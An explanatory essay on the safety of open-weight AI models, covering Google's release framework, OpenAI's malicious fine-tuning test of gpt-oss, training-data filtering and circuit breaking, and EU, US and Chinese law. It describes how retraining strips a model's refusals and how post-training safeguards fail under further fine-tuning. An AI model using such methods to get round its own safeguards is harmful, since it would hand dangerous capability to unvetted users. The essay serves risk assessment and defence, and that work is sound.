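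Gemini 3.7 Flash came fairly close to the critical level for CBRN risk. Experts who tested it found a modest advantage over searching the web, and some of them obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios. Google DeepMind kept the model below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. This reasoning may be good enough for a hosted model, where Google can watch for such steering. It would give little assurance about an open model of similar ability, because an expert could train it to need less steering and then share the result with people who have no expertise.

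Google has become more cautious with its newest closed models. On 30 September 2026 it initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It also withheld the next flagship, Carbon, letting only selected cybersecurity defenders use it while Google gathered feedback and revised its guardrails, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google opened Carbon to the public about two weeks later but still limits access to a cybersecurity version with fewer guardrails. These staged releases show how much Google now relies on controlling access, though they don't prove that either model crossed a threshold.

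Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) groups the model's protections under five headings: training, runtime safeguards, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, control of the system, and trusted access for selected users. If the weights were released, only the effects of training would come with them, and users could train those away.

### What the framework allows for open weights

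Google acknowledges this problem in version 3.1, noting that people who obtain a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards. It still allows itself to publish the weights of a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, provided the model first passes two tests.

The deployment test is whether safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. For a model at a critical level, Google also requires a safety case (a written argument that the risk is acceptable) and approval from an internal governance body before release.

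The security test concerns theft of the weights. Google recommends a level of protection for each threshold. For CBRN, that level includes defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. But Google may accept less protection if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

Any framework that permits open releases needs an exception like this one, because it makes no sense to require strong security for a file that the company intends to give away. The exception waives only the security test. Google must still apply the deployment test, so it can't use the exception to publish a dangerous model whenever the benefits look large.

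An open model above a critical level could hardly pass an honest deployment test. The safeguards Google lists include safety training, monitoring, account moderation, fixes for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and identity checks. Most of these require Google to host the model. An open release also has the widest possible scope, and Google would struggle to learn how often people misuse the model.

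Google also argues that if a rival has published a similarly capable model with few protections, the marginal risk of releasing its own "is likely low". Google defines its critical levels for misuse against a world without generative AI, a fixed baseline that keeps many small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. But when Google decides whether to release a model, it compares the model with those of rivals, and that baseline moves with each new release. A model could therefore be dangerous by Google's definition and still qualify for release because someone else had published a similar one first.

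The framework's security exception also gives Google more latitude than it claimed for Gemma 3. The Gemma Team promised to share models only when confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks". The exception applies to models that have reached a critical level, where one would expect a stricter standard, yet it requires only that the benefits outweigh the risks. Google makes that judgement itself, and the framework doesn't commit it to publishing its reasoning before it releases the weights.

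## What would adequate safety testing of an open-weight model involve?

Google tested Gemma 3 in the form it released. Anyone who downloads the weights can modify the model, so a developer should judge an open release by what other people could feasibly build from it. For example, a specialist might train the model further in a hazardous field or connect it to a search engine. The developer doesn't have to consider modifications that would take enough resources to build an equally good model from scratch, because an attacker with those resources gains little from the release.

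Further training can weaken refusals and other safety behaviour. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) measured such a decline in Gemma 3 4B, using an AI judge to score how harmful the model's answers had become.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested for this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually report how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker will change that version. They cite Meta's Llama 3 and the first Gemma as examples of this practice.

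OpenAI therefore trained its own model, gpt-oss, to do harmful tasks, a method that Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They wanted to know how capable the model could become compared with models people already had, and how easily someone else could make it that capable. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a similar model from scratch. The test covered biology and cybersecurity but left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level in that area.

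The team first produced a version that refused almost no requests but kept its general abilities. It then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges. It mainly compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

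| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1 |
| Written questions on creating biological threats | Lower | Within noise of three others |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
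| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The written questions on biological threats show why testing only the released version can mislead. That version scored zero because it refused to answer, but after retraining, the model beat the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. A developer that looked only at the first score would have learned that the refusals worked, but not how well the model could answer without them.

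Retraining helped much less with hacking. The original model had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the hacking scores, and none added more than four percentage points.

OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the model. The retrained versions generally performed no better than o3, which was itself below High. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the release may slightly increase the biological capability available from open models. They probably overstate that increase, because they did not retrain the competing models in the same way.

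The test has serious limits. It relies on OpenAI's threshold and OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below it, so it will not persuade anyone who distrusts that judgement. o3 may also have been only just below the threshold, since OpenAI had decided only weeks earlier to treat its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Few small developers could afford a computing budget in the millions, let alone the specialist data and in-house training tools.

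A test of this kind can show that a retrained model is at least as dangerous as the test found, but it can't rule out that someone else will make it more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple software tools, and they did not try training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The results will also become outdated, because training methods and tools will improve while the downloaded weights stay in circulation. Repeating the test later could at least warn defenders and inform the next release.

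Wallace and colleagues also advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, since small increases can add up over a series of releases.

### What the same test would have added for Gemma 3

Google rated Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge as low based on a multiple-choice test. Giving the same questions to a version trained not to refuse would have shown whether refusals had lowered the score. Testing a version with extra biology training and web search would have given some idea of how much more capable a specialist could make the model.

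Google could also have asked human experts and other open models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the same questions. It could then have used the experts' score as a reference point for "low" and the other models' scores to test its claim that the release barely changed overall risk.

The computing would have cost Google little. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran adversarial training on 6.9-billion-parameter models, and each run took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards. The same run on Gemma 3 27B would need roughly four times as much computation. OpenAI's reinforcement learning needed far more, but a modest test would have been much better than none. Expert graders and good questions would probably have cost more than the computing.

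The test questions also need checking. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 25 per cent expected from random guessing. They therefore removed every question that three other models had answered correctly when shown only the answer options, leaving 868 of the original 1,273. High WMDP scores may overstate what a model knows. Google's private questions could have a similar weakness, which the Gemma 3 report does not discuss.

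### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model

Malicious fine-tuning tests measure a model's danger after training, when problems are expensive to fix. Developers can act earlier by filtering hazardous text out of the training data. This helps because removing a model's refusals won't bring out knowledge it never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without text on biology relevant to weapons. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist. Documents with at least two went to a small classifier, which judged their content. Because more than 91 per cent of documents cleared the first check, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed the roughly 8 per cent of documents that the blocklist flagged.

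The filtered models showed little knowledge of the hazardous topics, scoring at about chance on tests that presented each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability on tests of academic knowledge, common sense and reading.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved somewhat but still performed well below the unfiltered one. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after the initial training.

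Those later methods try to suppress knowledge that a model already has, and earlier studies had consistently undone them within several hundred training steps. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous material. It did about as well as filtering on ordinary tests, but it quickly failed when they trained the model on harmless Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models were unaffected. A business that adapted a circuit-breaking model to its own documents could therefore destroy the safeguard without meaning to.

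Filtering leaves a large gap, though, because O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use an answer contained in a passage they were given. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences they tested withstood further training and supplied text together. This matters for Gemma 3 because it works better from supplied documents than from memory.

In a post on the forum LessWrong in autumn 2026, the paper's first author worried that it had "painted a too rosy picture" and called filtering alone insufficient for open-weight safety (O'Brien, 2026). The paper had argued that giving a model documents adds little risk, since anyone who can find the right ones can read them without a model. O'Brien now thinks this reasoning applied to the chatbots of 2025 but not to AI agents, which had greatly sped up O'Brien's own experiments even though O'Brien already knew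 how to code.

Ten thousand steps is also a modest barrier in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, and they expect good training data to be harder to obtain. The WMDP questions and documents, which are fairly harmless stand-ins for such data, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

It is also unclear how well filtering works in larger models. OpenAI filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. Half of a large biology dataset may be enough to learn from. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific domain, and less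 well against tendencies such as toxic language.

Hacking is an awkward case because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the restrictions. The restricted model still beat its predecessor, and Baptista reports no test of whether retraining would restore the lost ability.

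O'Brien and colleagues count Google among the developers that mention data filtering without giving precise details. Gemma 3 might have been well suited to filtering because Google trained all the Gemma 3 models by distillation. Lee and colleagues, whom O'Brien and colleagues cite, suppressed unwanted abilities by distilling models on filtered data, but they tried this only on models of up to 500 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of Gemma 3 27B.

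### How much assurance to demand

People who write about open-weight safety mostly agree that open-weight releases have real benefits and real risks. They disagree about who should have to prove what, and how capable a model must be before proof is required.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels, propose tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Before publishing an advanced model's weights, a developer would have to provide credible evidence that it could effectively reduce the risks. The researchers consider it dangerous to wait for proof of harm, because a release can't be reversed. They don't want the same rules for every model, since open models vary widely in size. Among the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times as large as others.

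Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.AI, a Chinese company that has a stake in openness because it publishes the weights of its own models. They want developers to test what an attacker could extract through retraining, and they would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer can't monitor its use. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners and then to users of its hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

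But the two organisations would base these demands on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that surpassed them would need intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

Defenders of open release have a good argument that a test like OpenAI's would have been excessive for Gemma 3. The model trailed Google's best closed models in science by more than 20 points. If every developer of a small model had to spend millions on testing, universities and start-ups might stop releasing them, and a few large companies would gain more control over AI. People who need a model in a neglected language, or one that keeps medical records on the premises, would also lose out. Kapoor and colleagues argued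 in a 2024 paper on open models that researchers had too little evidence to say how much risk these models added beyond that of existing technology.

This is a good argument against requiring multimillion-dollar tests for every release. It doesn't explain why Google withheld the scores from tests it had already run, or why it didn't report testing a retrained version when a basic one would have been cheap. Even a simplified evaluation should produce a score that outsiders can compare. The case for more testing also gets stronger as small models improve, and Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could eventually reach OpenAI's High level.

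### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must run evaluations, including adversarial tests, and must reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate allows six operations for each parameter and training token, two to process the token and four to adjust the weights. For Gemma 3 27B, this gives

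6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴,

or a little under a quarter of the threshold.

The estimate leaves out post-training and the teacher model. A teacher needs about two operations per parameter to process each token, so one with 276 billion parameters that processed all 14 trillion tokens would bring the total to 10²⁵ operations. The Act's preamble counts computation spent on synthetic data and fine-tuning, so the teacher's computation might count too, but Google has not said how large the teacher was. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Still, Google probably had no duty under the Act to test Gemma 3 for CBRN risks.

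The Act's open-source exemption makes little difference to this. It frees developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. Models with systemic risk don't qualify. Developers who do qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

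Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence clearly meets the licence condition. Gemma 3's terms probably don't, because they ban certain uses and let Google restrict use or end the agreement. A lawyer could still argue that they grant all four permissions. The question is not yet urgent, because the Act gives models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

The summary that Google published under the Act, *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), covers Gemma 4. It says that Google's filtering may remove pornographic or violent content and child sexual abuse material, but it does not mention text relevant to weapons. Readers therefore cannot tell from it whether Google tried anything like the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

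American law was looser in July 2025, when Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal framework specific to open weights. President Trump had already rescinded his predecessor's reporting requirements for advanced AI. California's SB 53, signed that September, requires developers to publish safety information about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is about 44 times the estimated training compute for Gemma 3.

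China may impose stricter rules on AI that can be used for hacking. Baptista reports that China proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict exports of tools that help find software vulnerabilities. If regulators treat publishing weights as an export, the rules could block some open releases.
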